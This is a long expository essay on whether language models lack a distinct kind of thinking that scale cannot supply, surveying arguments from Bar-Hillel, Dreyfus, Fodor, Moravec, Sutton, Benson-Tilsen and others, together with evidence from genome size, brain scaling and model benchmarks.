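# Whether language models lack a different kind of thinking, and whether scale can supply it

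## What is in dispute when people say language models lack a kind of thinking?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Language models underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the "agents" that write software or search the web with little supervision. These systems now do a large share of the intellectual tasks that people do at a desk. Whether they have general intelligence is a separate question. General intelligence is the ability to learn and do what a capable person can, across unfamiliar domains. Researchers who agree that something is missing disagree about what it is. Some expect more training of the current kind to supply it. Others think that people use at least one mental process that this training does not produce, that nobody yet understands this process, and that counting finished tasks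 understates its importance.

### How engineers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 billion. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, engineers run the network over web pages, books and transcripts and have it repeatedly predict the next token. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the words "deserved" and "expected" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one.

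If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error on that prediction is −ln *p*. For example, if the next word was "deserved", the error is 1.39 at a probability of 0.25, 0.69 at 0.5, and zero at certainty. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make "deserved" more likely. The average error over all predictions is called the loss. Nobody writes grammar or geography into the program, so whatever the model has of either comes from adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss.

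After pretraining, a network continues text and makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on conversations and instructions. They also pay people to compare several of its answers and choose the best. The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests, and training strengthens the choices that led to success. After this training, models write out long working before they answer, including false starts and corrections, and they get more answers right. Developers also connect them to tools like a search engine or a place to run code. By late 2026 the long working is standard. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 does it on every request and has no setting to turn it off.

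"Scale" means the amount of computation, data and parameters that go into training. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that give a model's loss from its size and its training data. "Scale alone" means raising these quantities without a new kind of learning method. More reinforcement learning on more checkable problems counts as scale alone, but a method that let a model retain what it learned from a month on the job would be new. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) draws the line less strictly. It describes the scaling hypothesis as the claim that larger models, more data and more computation will yield systems approaching general intelligence, "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements". That last clause would let almost any future success count in the hypothesis's favor.

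### What a difference in kind would be

Calling a difference one of kind settles nothing unless some result could show the claim to be false. A usable definition of a difference in kind is a process that people use and that no practical amount of additional data, parameters and computation of the present sort would produce. The word "practical" matters because theorists have shown that transformers, the type of network behind present language models, can in principle carry out general reasoning if they write out their intermediate steps. As *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post from the AI safety community, points out, this means only that nobody can rule such reasoning out. It doesn't show whether training will ever produce it.

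The same post describes one such test. Language models at the time were bad at planning how to rearrange a set of colored blocks, though larger models did better. When researchers disguised the problems by replacing the ordinary words with arbitrary ones and keeping the logic, even the largest models solved almost none. This seemed to be evidence of a missing process, although some of the disguised versions would have baffled people too. A few months later, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both versions, and the post's author added a note saying that the result should shift opinion significantly toward the view that language models can reason generally. Both sides could cite the result as support. The improvement came within months, as one side would expect, but it came from a new method and not from scale alone, since o1-preview was among the first models trained by reinforcement learning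 to reason at length. That method is now part of standard training, so any claim about what "current training" cannot produce needs a date.

People often confuse this claim with two others. The first is that language models work differently from brains, which is plainly true. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* lists several differences: models did not evolve, they usually have no bodies, their operators can pause and copy them, and they encountered language before anything else. These differences don't show whether a model has a particular ability. The second claim is that a model is "just" predicting the next token. This doesn't show it either, because the description applies equally to GPT-2, which wrote fluent but chaotic English, and GPT-5, which is a competent programmer, so it can't explain the difference between them.

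Chess shows how well a program can do with a process different from a person's. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that chess players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, drawn by a vague awareness of the whole position, and then "count out" the moves one by one. Programs could only count out, and Dreyfus thought this was why no program of the day could play even amateur chess. He was probably right that people and programs played chess differently. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, largely by counting out millions of positions a second.

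The other claim is that models are not conscious, meaning that they have no subjective experience. This may be so, but the dispute here is about ability, and whether a system has experiences doesn't settle which intellectual tasks it can do. A specific pattern of error does bear on ability. After training on a fact in one direction ("A is B"), models have often failed to produce it in the other ("B is A"), which suggests that they store knowledge in a way that people do not. To establish a difference in kind, one would also have to show that the error persists with more training.

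### Three positions

The continuity view holds that the remaining gap is one of degree and closes with more of the current kind of training. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 piece that extending the straight lines on the graphs makes it "strikingly plausible" that AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. One argument for the view is arithmetic, and *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* credits it to the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and a task needs 15 correct steps in a row, it finishes the task 46 percent of the time (0.95¹⁵). If the error per step falls to 1 percent, it finishes 86 percent of the time. A modest gain in reliability then looks like a new ability. Supporters can also point to a series of critics who said language models would never do something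 that the next model did. The arithmetic fits long tasks best and is less useful for explaining failures on short, easy ones.

On the missing-mechanism view, people use at least one process that current training does not produce at any practical scale. François Chollet, who devised the ARC visual puzzles, argued in 2024 that language models match problems against a large store of earlier examples, and that no amount of scaling would let them do an AI researcher's work. Models did badly on his puzzles then and do far better now. Some critics say the missing process is concept formation, which means arriving at a new idea oneself instead of taking it from others. Others name sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets from a given amount of data or experience, or continual learning, which is lasting learning from new experience without losing what came before. A common argument is that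 text records the results of thinking but leaves out much of the process. Bakshi, a lawyer, thinks there is no single missing ingredient and proposes 23 requirements, none reducible to another, but the argument is conceptual and its predictions have not yet been tested.

People don't divide neatly into these camps. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has said both that predicting text teaches a network a model of the world and that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never come near human intelligence. Their claim no longer strictly applies to the leading models, which also train on images and by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

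A third position is that the gap is real but AI can transform the world without anyone closing it first. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes one version, in which language models are a cultural technology like writing, the printing press or markets, which change societies deeply but gradually. In a commercial version, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a limited set of sectors that can use the best models profitably, such as chip design and finance, rather than from the economy at large. In a much faster version, from the comments under *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, language models become good enough to automate the search for better algorithms and find something that beats the transformer, and this successor supplies whatever they lacked.

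Another commenter there objected that language models are bad at searching an unfamiliar domain, and the third position seems to depend on whether that is true. If the missing ability is a bottleneck, strength in other abilities will not make up for its absence. Mitchell raises a milder form of this worry, which is that tests measure tasks, whereas a job ties many tasks together and keeps changing. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them, but ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists.

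### The first-step fallacy

Almost since the field began, people have warned that progress does not mean the goal is near. In 1952, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, by his own estimate, the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. By 1958, some 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) surveyed their results and conceded that they had solved many problems, but said that these were just the simplest ones and that the "few" remaining were very hard.

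The reasoning is in an appendix, Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). A twenty-word Russian sentence, with several English equivalents for many of its words, can have a few tens of thousands of possible renderings. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four cuts the number to 3⁴, or 81. That eliminates more than 99 percent of the possibilities, but the four remaining words are the ones that no dictionary or rule of grammar could settle. Bar-Hillel used an earlier phrase, the "80% fallacy", for the mistake of thinking that a little polishing would finish the job. He wrote that the last 20 percent would take many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few percent would stay out of reach whatever anyone did.

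Bar-Hillel's example was "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. Readers take "pen" to mean a playpen because they know how big boxes and writing pens are. He claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do the same, because it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". Pretraining on a large part of the public web turned out to provide something like that encyclopedia, and current language models interpret the sentence easily. This took some sixty years, so he was right that programs were far from being able to do it, though wrong that they never could.

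Dreyfus extended the warning to all of artificial intelligence. Two leading researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". He answered that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. He argued that the field faced a discontinuity, rather than a continuum on which each further step takes more effort. He thought some kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, for which the human brain was the only existing prototype. He stated this missing-mechanism view in 1965, but mixed it with weaker claims. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his argument that a computer-controlled arm could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong.

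The name "first-step fallacy" comes from Bar-Hillel by way of Dreyfus, who later defined it as the belief that "we have been inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists it first among four fallacies. The second is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, when perception and small talk had proved harder to automate than chess. The third is to use "wishful mnemonics", names that imply an ability no one has demonstrated. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND has not shown that it understands anything, and a test with "reading comprehension" in its title may measure something much narrower. The fourth is to assume that intelligence is entirely in the brain and does not depend on the body. Mitchell did not claim to settle whether more layers and more data would bring understanding or whether something more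 fundamental was missing, which in 2021 was still "a matter of debate".

That essay's complaint that each success is narrow no longer fits so well. Deep Blue only played chess, so its victory was weak evidence about intelligence in general, but a single present-day language model writes code, translates and solves hard mathematical problems. Mitchell's 2026 essay complains instead that the abilities are jagged, meaning far above people at some tasks and far below them at others that people find similar or easier. In one of its examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant remarks like this made several models do dramatically worse. A person who can do olympiad mathematics can also count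 fruit, so an employer can use an exam result to judge skills the exam did not test. That inference is unsafe with a jagged system. Still, the models in the Apple study are several generations old, and jaggedness alone does not decide between the continuity view, on which the weak abilities improve as training grows, and the missing-mechanism view, which requires at least one of them to stay weak.

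The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than earlier ones, but their abilities are still uneven. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon all appeared within ten days in November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Fable 5.2 first, at 65, on an index that combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, as described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In testing, a specialized OpenAI model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. On GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from high-value professions, the best model at the start of November scored only 12 percent. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Astra has since taken the lead while doing badly at software engineering. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But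 Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Controlling a body is harder still for these models. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that when nine models steered a simulated humanoid robot, all nine crossed a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. Not all of these failures are failures of thinking. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, new control software raised Astra's success rate at standing bottles upright from five attempts in ten to ten in ten, with no change to the model.

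## How complex is the human thinking that nobody can yet explain?

It is hard to say what language models lack, because nobody can yet explain how people do many of the things that models do badly. But people can fail to explain even something simple, because they can't observe it or because nobody has had the right idea yet. For most of history nobody knew why children resemble their parents, and a large part of the answer turned out to be DNA, a code with four letters. So the lack of an explanation doesn't show that the thinking is very complex, or that engineers are unlikely to reproduce it soon.

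### What cognitive science explains least

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of which mental processes resist explanation. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he separated input systems, such as vision, from central systems, which settle what a person believes. An input system works quickly on a narrow range of information and ignores the rest of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Central systems have no such limit. Someone wondering why a friend is late may draw on the weather, a football match and a remark the friend made in March, and nothing marks these facts as relevant in advance. Fodor called a process global if it can draw on anything a person believes, or depends on how all the beliefs fit together. The more global a process is, he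 wrote, "the less anybody understands it". Analogical reasoning is very global, and he thought nobody understood it at all.

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor explained why he found the problem so hard. People constantly infer the best explanation of what they see, and the best explanation is partly the simplest. But simplicity depends on context. The claim that the butler had a key makes one theory of a burglary simpler and another more complicated, so nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether it simplifies a theory. A classical computer program works on the form and arrangement of symbols. To judge simplicity, it would have to weigh the claim against all its other stored beliefs, and even 100 beliefs can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, yet people make these judgments in seconds. Fodor concluded that the computational theory of mind, which he had done much to establish,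 covered only part of the mind.

Language models can now handle Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen. It is a small example of the problem that worried Fodor, because nothing in the sentence indicates that the size of a playpen matters. In a transformer, the processing of each token can draw on every earlier token in the text, and training determines which ones matter. So machines can do at least some global inference, and Fodor was too pessimistic about that. Choosing between scientific theories, however, requires far more of it than interpreting one sentence. Engineers have also reproduced some global inference without finding out how people do it, and they understand only parts of how the network does it.

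Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that people lack explanations because "we can know more than we can tell" (*The Tacit Dimension*, 1966). A person can pick out a familiar face among a million others without being able to say how. His earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), gives the example of cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall steers toward the fall, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and it wouldn't help a beginner. But the rule is short, so people may be unable to describe a skill even when an important part of it is simple.

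The roboticist Hans Moravec noted in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving about. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have needed to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". The simulated robot that crossed a warehouse but couldn't load a washing machine is consistent with his explanation.

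Fodor and Moravec rank the parts of the mind in nearly opposite orders. Fodor thought science was making progress on perception but none on how people form beliefs, while Moravec thought reasoning was the shallow, recent part of the mind. Both could be right, because Fodor was ranking processes by how well anyone understands them and Moravec by how hard they are to build. If so, a lack of explanation is poor evidence of complexity. But Moravec's ranking may not cover what Fodor had in mind. Checkers and intelligence tests require reasoning within fixed limits, and the ability to notice which of a million facts matters could belong to the older parts of the mind that underlie reasoning.

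### Does unexplained mean complex?

Researchers have repeatedly built systems that do tasks nobody could explain how to do. In 2014 DeepFace, a neural network at Facebook, correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person a little over 97 percent of the time, about as often as people did, though nobody had first put Polanyi's tacit knowledge of faces into words. The computer scientist Richard Sutton generalized from such cases in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had tried to build what people know about the subject into their systems. In each field, search and learning, general methods that improve as computers get faster, worked better.

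Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and concluded that researchers should build only the methods that can find such complexity and leave the finding to the machine. The question then becomes how complex the learning process is. A person's knowledge of faces may be extremely intricate even if they acquired it through a much simpler learning process.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the common further conclusion that computing power is what matters, not clever algorithms. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he argues that someone still has to come up with the general methods, which are also ideas, only more abstract. He returned to the point in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with another AI safety researcher, Abram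 Demski. He thinks the ideas researchers need concern how learning and feedback fit together and have little to do with particular subjects such as vision.

Evidence from Go supports both men's views. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which the company described in 2017, learned without any human games and beat its predecessors, as Sutton would expect. But its programmers wrote the procedure that searches through possible moves. On the Elo scale used in chess and Go, the network was rated 3,055 without the search and 5,185 with it, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never win a game. A commenter under the debate notes that MuZero, a successor that learned the rules of its games, still relied on a search procedure that people designed.

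Training also reinforces an ability only if it improves the score on the training tasks, however useful the ability would be elsewhere. Developers favor tasks that are short and easy to score, with many examples available, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that much of what shows real understanding has none of these features. However, networks acquire many abilities, such as grammar, that nobody rewarded directly. They might acquire the missing process in the same way if it helped with some training task, but nobody can tell whether it would help without knowing what it is.

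Nick Tarleton pressed this objection in the comments on the 2023 post, writing that learning methods have produced rich structure out of proportion to the understanding that people put into them. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was true of evolution but doubted that it was nearly as true of neural networks. He thought that a network trained on data stays fairly close to the data, and that one that learns from playing Go must contain some new structure, but not the sort that could hold most interesting mathematical concepts.

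### What the size of the genome rules out

The size of the genome limits how complex the inborn part of human thinking can be. Each position in the genome holds one of four letters, which takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits to record. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, so it contains at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, slightly more than fits on a compact disc. That information has to specify the rest of the body as well as everything inborn about the brain.

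The genome is too small to list the brain's wiring, a limit the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck" in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying the neuron at the far end of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A complete list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genes can therefore only supply rules for growing the wiring and for letting experience adjust it.

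The usable part of the genome is probably much smaller than the whole. Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8 percent of the sequence, or about 60 megabytes. That is small for a modern program, and only part of it concerns the brain.

The genome's counterpart in a language model is the program that sets up the network and trains it. Leaving aside the software libraries it relies on, that program can be a few thousand lines long, or some hundreds of kilobytes. Sixty megabytes is at least a hundred times that, which leaves plenty of room for ideas that the training program lacks. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes, nearly 500 times as much as the whole genome, but they hold what the model has learned, so they correspond more closely to the connections in an adult's brain. Zador used the bottleneck to argue for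 inborn structure. A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Neither has had time to learn these skills, so much of the learning must have happened during evolution and been compressed into the genome.

A short program can still be hard to find. A 256-bit encryption key takes up only 32 bytes, but a computer testing a trillion keys a second would need more than 10⁵⁷ years to try them all. A key is the worst case, because a nearly correct key is as useless as any other wrong one. Evolution had an easier search, because even a slightly better brain helps an animal survive. The difficulty of the search depends on whether small improvements lead all the way to the goal, and nobody can work that out from the program's size.

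Benson-Tilsen accepts that the design is short. He writes that strong minds are "the most structurally rich things ever", but that this doesn't mean they need a long program. He compares them to living cells. Craig Venter and his colleagues made a partly synthetic organism, and Benson-Tilsen asks how long it would take anyone to design a self-replicating organism without copying DNA from an existing one. Venter's 2016 work strengthens the comparison. His group reduced a bacterium's genome to 531,000 letters, or about 130 kilobytes. They could not say what 149 of its 473 genes did, although removing them killed the cell or badly slowed its growth.

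### The argument from evolution

In his debate with Demski, Benson-Tilsen's main argument starts from the claim that a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, each as general as search, probability or learning by small corrections. He argues that evolution accumulated such ideas and that people have discovered few of them. He doesn't think the performance of current systems is strong evidence that researchers have found the rest, and he points to their poor results on really new problems and to how much data they need.

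Benson-Tilsen thinks evolution found so many because it varied brains along a great many dimensions, in many lineages at once, over a very long time. He also credits the feedback it got. A mutation that slightly changes how a brain learns has twenty years of life to take effect, and selection acts on the outcome, whether the change improves mental operations that last half a second, five minutes or five years. AI researchers mostly get their feedback from short tasks, and they try out ideas in small training runs before paying for a large one, so they tend to notice the improvements that show up in those conditions. Benson-Tilsen expects this to produce systems that are good at whatever was easy to reach and oddly weak elsewhere, and Demski agrees. Developers can lengthen the tasks, but not to twenty years. Benson-Tilsen still expects people to build a general intelligence about a million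 times faster than evolution did.

Demski accepts that more ideas are needed but doubts that they are as hard as Benson-Tilsen thinks. Benson-Tilsen had compared intelligence to a bridge, which can't be made just by piling up steel. Demski answered that by this reasoning bridges were always a long way off, and that the odds change a great deal once people are trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen replied that the builders still have to understand loads, and that anyone who gives a date should know roughly what is left to understand. This is a fair demand to make of people with confident forecasts, but it also applies to Benson-Tilsen, who offers no estimate of how many ideas are missing. When asked why he believes that much difficult work remains, he said that it was "fundamentally" a matter of priors, meaning what he thought likely before looking at the evidence from AI.

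A commenter who posts as Max H used evolution to argue against the 2023 post. Max H wrote that evolution puts an upper limit on the difficulty, because a very crude process fit general intelligence into a box of 1,000 cubic centimeters that runs on 10 watts. There can have been only a limited number of independent, very hard obstacles if evolution got past them all by inefficient trial and error. Nervous systems are about 600 million years old, so if evolution overcame ten great obstacles one after another, each took roughly 60 million years on average. Blind mutation does not solve a problem like the encryption key in that time. Max H added that language models had already overcome some of the obstacles, perhaps the easier ones, in far less time.

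Benson-Tilsen agreed that evolution is inefficient but objected to calling it brute force. He said it starts from a large stock of design ideas, in the genome and in how living things depend on one another, and searches in many directions at once. People who propose to rerun evolution on a computer tend to leave these features out. In his post, he expects most such simulations to stall early, because the shortcuts that save computation also close off directions that mattered. Another commenter doubted the evidence from language models, since early computers had also overcome a seemingly great obstacle by proving mathematical theorems.

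Max H's limit has another weakness. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2012 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, points out that anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion, the people there will look back and see that evolution succeeded. Its success therefore shows that evolving intelligence is possible, but is much weaker evidence that it was likely. Octopuses and crows became clever along lines that separated from ours long ago, so at least part of the path to human intelligence can't have depended on a freak accident. There is no similar evidence for science or complex language, which only one living species has.

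### One core or many mechanisms

If language models do lack something, it could be a single process or a large collection of them. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that it is a single process, which a system either has or doesn't. He compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Even very simple systems can be Turing-complete, while systems that fall just short of it can do much less. Ruthenis thinks human thought is universal in a similar way. People can represent any structure, and they can combine many details into a new concept with its own rules, as when they think of a market instead of thousands of individual traders. He thinks any agent in a world too large to represent in full would need this ability.

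Ruthenis thinks language models lack this kind of thinking. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 can work out that 3 plus vulpnftj is 2, though it has almost certainly never seen the word before. Ruthenis thinks it does this by putting the new name and number into a procedure for variables that it already has. He believes models do everything this way, using procedures at many levels of abstraction, and that only further training can add a new one.

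The first commenter on Ruthenis's post noted that Turing-completeness is easy to achieve. If general intelligence is like that, neural networks may already have had it in 1995, and all progress since then would be a matter of degree. The commenter also asked what the world would look like if no such threshold existed. Ruthenis said that people would keep meeting animals they couldn't make sense of, such as an octopus whose odd routines always worked for reasons nobody could grasp. He takes the absence of such animals as evidence that human understanding is universal. This is weak evidence, because something beyond human understanding might look like noise, and then nobody would list it among the things they had failed to understand. He also concedes that a weak general intelligence is very hard to distinguish from a large stock of procedures by its behavior, which makes his view difficult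 to test.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, draws on neuroscience to argue in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack. He had earlier estimated that 96 percent of the human brain by volume, chiefly the cortex and the cerebellum, learns from scratch within a lifetime, while a smaller set of older structures supplies drives and reflexes. An experiment on ferrets gives this idea some support. Around 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That region developed cells tuned to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does, and the animals used it to see. The cells were arranged in a less orderly way than in normal visual cortex, so the region's inborn makeup also had some effect.

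Byrnes holds the missing-mechanism view and thinks the mechanism is fairly simple. If he is right, researchers might need only one good idea to supply what scale alone cannot.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, took the opposite view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He asked what magical trick makes people intelligent and answered, "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought intelligence comes from a great variety of processes working together. Brain injuries seem to support him. Damage to one small region can leave people unable to recognize faces, although they still recognize objects and reason normally. But a uniform learning process can evidently produce specialized regions that had no mechanism of their own from birth. Literate adults have a region that specializes in written words, and writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution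 to have prepared a place for it.

Listing what models do badly won't settle the matter either. Mateusz Bagiński, who took part in the live discussion that preceded the written debate, suggests that many separate failures may have one hidden cause, which developers probably won't remove by fixing the failures one at a time. Demski is less worried, since developers can keep trying. Another commenter thinks the cause is a lack of continual learning together with limits on how deeply a network can reason internally. Benson-Tilsen distrusts any answer of the form "we just need X", because people easily mistake a weak version of X for the full one. His example in the 2023 post is self-play. Go programs improve by playing against copies of themselves, and children also learn by playing, but he thinks children's play contains many more ideas.

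### Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

People became far more capable than other apes in a few million years. If evolution did this mainly by enlarging an existing design, that is a precedent for gaining abilities through scale. One commenter under the debate says it did, with nearly all the necessary architecture in place by the time of the first chimpanzees, or perhaps even the first macaques. The commenter cites no evidence, but the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has some for a similar claim.

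Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved brains into a uniform soup of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons, and counted them in small samples. They found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, about as many as expected for a primate brain of that size. Primate brains gain neurons almost in proportion to their weight. In rodents, larger brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh more than 30 kilograms. About 16 billion of the human neurons are in the cerebral cortex. An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but fewer than 6 billion of them are in its cortex.

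The genetic evidence is compatible with this. Human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. Recording their positions and what each changed to takes roughly 40 megabytes. About half of the changes happened on the human side, and most of those probably have no effect. Even including the stretches of DNA that one species gained or lost, what evolution added to an ape to make a person fits into a few tens of megabytes.

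A few tens of megabytes is still enough for a new mechanism, and counting neurons doesn't show how they are connected. People may not even have the most cortical neurons. Mortensen and colleagues, who used a different method, reported in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, which is more than twice the human figure. If that is correct, human abilities require more than a large number of cortical neurons. Obvious candidates for what else is needed are hands, language, a long childhood, and a culture that stores what earlier generations learned.

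Demski raises the possibility that language models are too small. He compares them to a parrot trained on the whole internet, which would do well on textbook examples and badly on anything new, and he notes that larger models generally learn more from the same data. But when evolution enlarged the brains of apes, those brains had already been developing for about half a billion years. The apes could already learn from a few attempts and remember what they had learned. A commenter claimed that by then only scaling was left to do. Benson-Tilsen denied this and said he had no idea how anyone could know it, which he admitted was also a reason not to be too confident in denying it. The commenter did not extend the claim to machines, and thought that scaling up current architectures was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

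## How much of thinking can be learned from the text it leaves behind?

Many different thought processes can produce the same text. Suppose two children write "7 × 8 = 56", one from memorizing the multiplication table and the other by adding up seven eights. A language model that trains on their work gets the same characters from both, and its loss is the same whichever method it learns. The difference only matters later, on a problem like 7,358 × 8,214, which isn't in the table.

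With more text, two methods can be distinguished by their loss. If the training text contains enough large multiplications, a network that has learned to calculate will get a lower loss than one that has memorized answers. But some kinds of thinking may leave so little trace that no realistic amount of text would distinguish them from simpler methods.

Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show that the network and the writer work alike. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a 2023 post, gives the example of a programmer who correctly predicts what a short program will print without translating it into machine instructions and running them one by one, as the computer does. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, list seven differences between how people form judgments and how models produce output, from perception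 to values. They conclude that scale makes the outputs more alike without bringing the processes any closer. Their argument is conceptual, and part of it describes a model's answer as a random walk from word to word. One could describe a person's speech the same way, so the description doesn't show what determines the next word.

### Cognitive dark matter

In 2026, three researchers who work on both brains and AI proposed the name "cognitive dark matter" for brain functions that shape people's behavior but are hard to infer from it. Psychologists have studied them for decades, but these functions barely show up in the data that engineers use to train and test models. The researchers think this is why models' abilities are uneven.

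They list six areas. Metacognition is knowing what one knows and noticing whether one is making progress. Cognitive flexibility is dropping a strategy that has stopped working. Abductive reasoning is inferring a new explanation from observations, which is close to what Fodor thought nobody understood. The others are lifelong learning, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. Text records some of these poorly. For example, a chemist may spend two years on wrong explanations and then publish an article that begins with the right one.

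They also ran a small test of flexibility, asking leading models of late 2025 to build a web page with three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. In follow-up sessions with a coding agent, they kept explaining what was wrong, hoping the agent would try another approach, but it never did. A person might have copied some checkmates out of a book. These models are now a year old, and one persistent failure doesn't rule out that more training would fix it.

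To find out whether developers test for such abilities, the researchers applied a scheme published by Bang Liu and colleagues in 2025 to the 37 tests that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when they launched Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The scheme sorts brain functions into three tiers by how far AI research has progressed on them.

| Tier | State of AI research | Examples | Tests in the launch documents |
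|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well developed | Recognizing images, understanding sentences | Several for GPT-4 in 2023, almost none by late 2025 |
| 2 | Partly developed | Planning, logical reasoning | Nearly all in late 2025 |
| 3 | Hardly explored | Cognitive flexibility, social reasoning | Two clear cases in late 2025 |

The two exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, in which a model helps simulated customers. GPT-5.2 classified each test by the functions it was designed to measure, and the researchers counted the highest tier. They repeated the classification 50 times to see whether the answers were stable, but a model can repeat the same mistake each time. Performance on a test can also depend on an ability the test wasn't designed to measure. For example, a system that never abandons a bad plan may be unable to complete a long programming task.

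The researchers want to keep current learning methods and add three kinds of data. The first is hidden quantities, such as how confident a person was, which psychologists estimate by fitting mathematical models to large numbers of people's choices. The second is records of people working through a task, such as eye movements and what they say when asked to think aloud. The third is brain recordings paired with behavior. They suggest collecting much of this data while people play games, with about 500 hours as a first milestone. In effect, they think models lack a training signal, whereas most supporters of the missing-mechanism view think models lack a way of learning.

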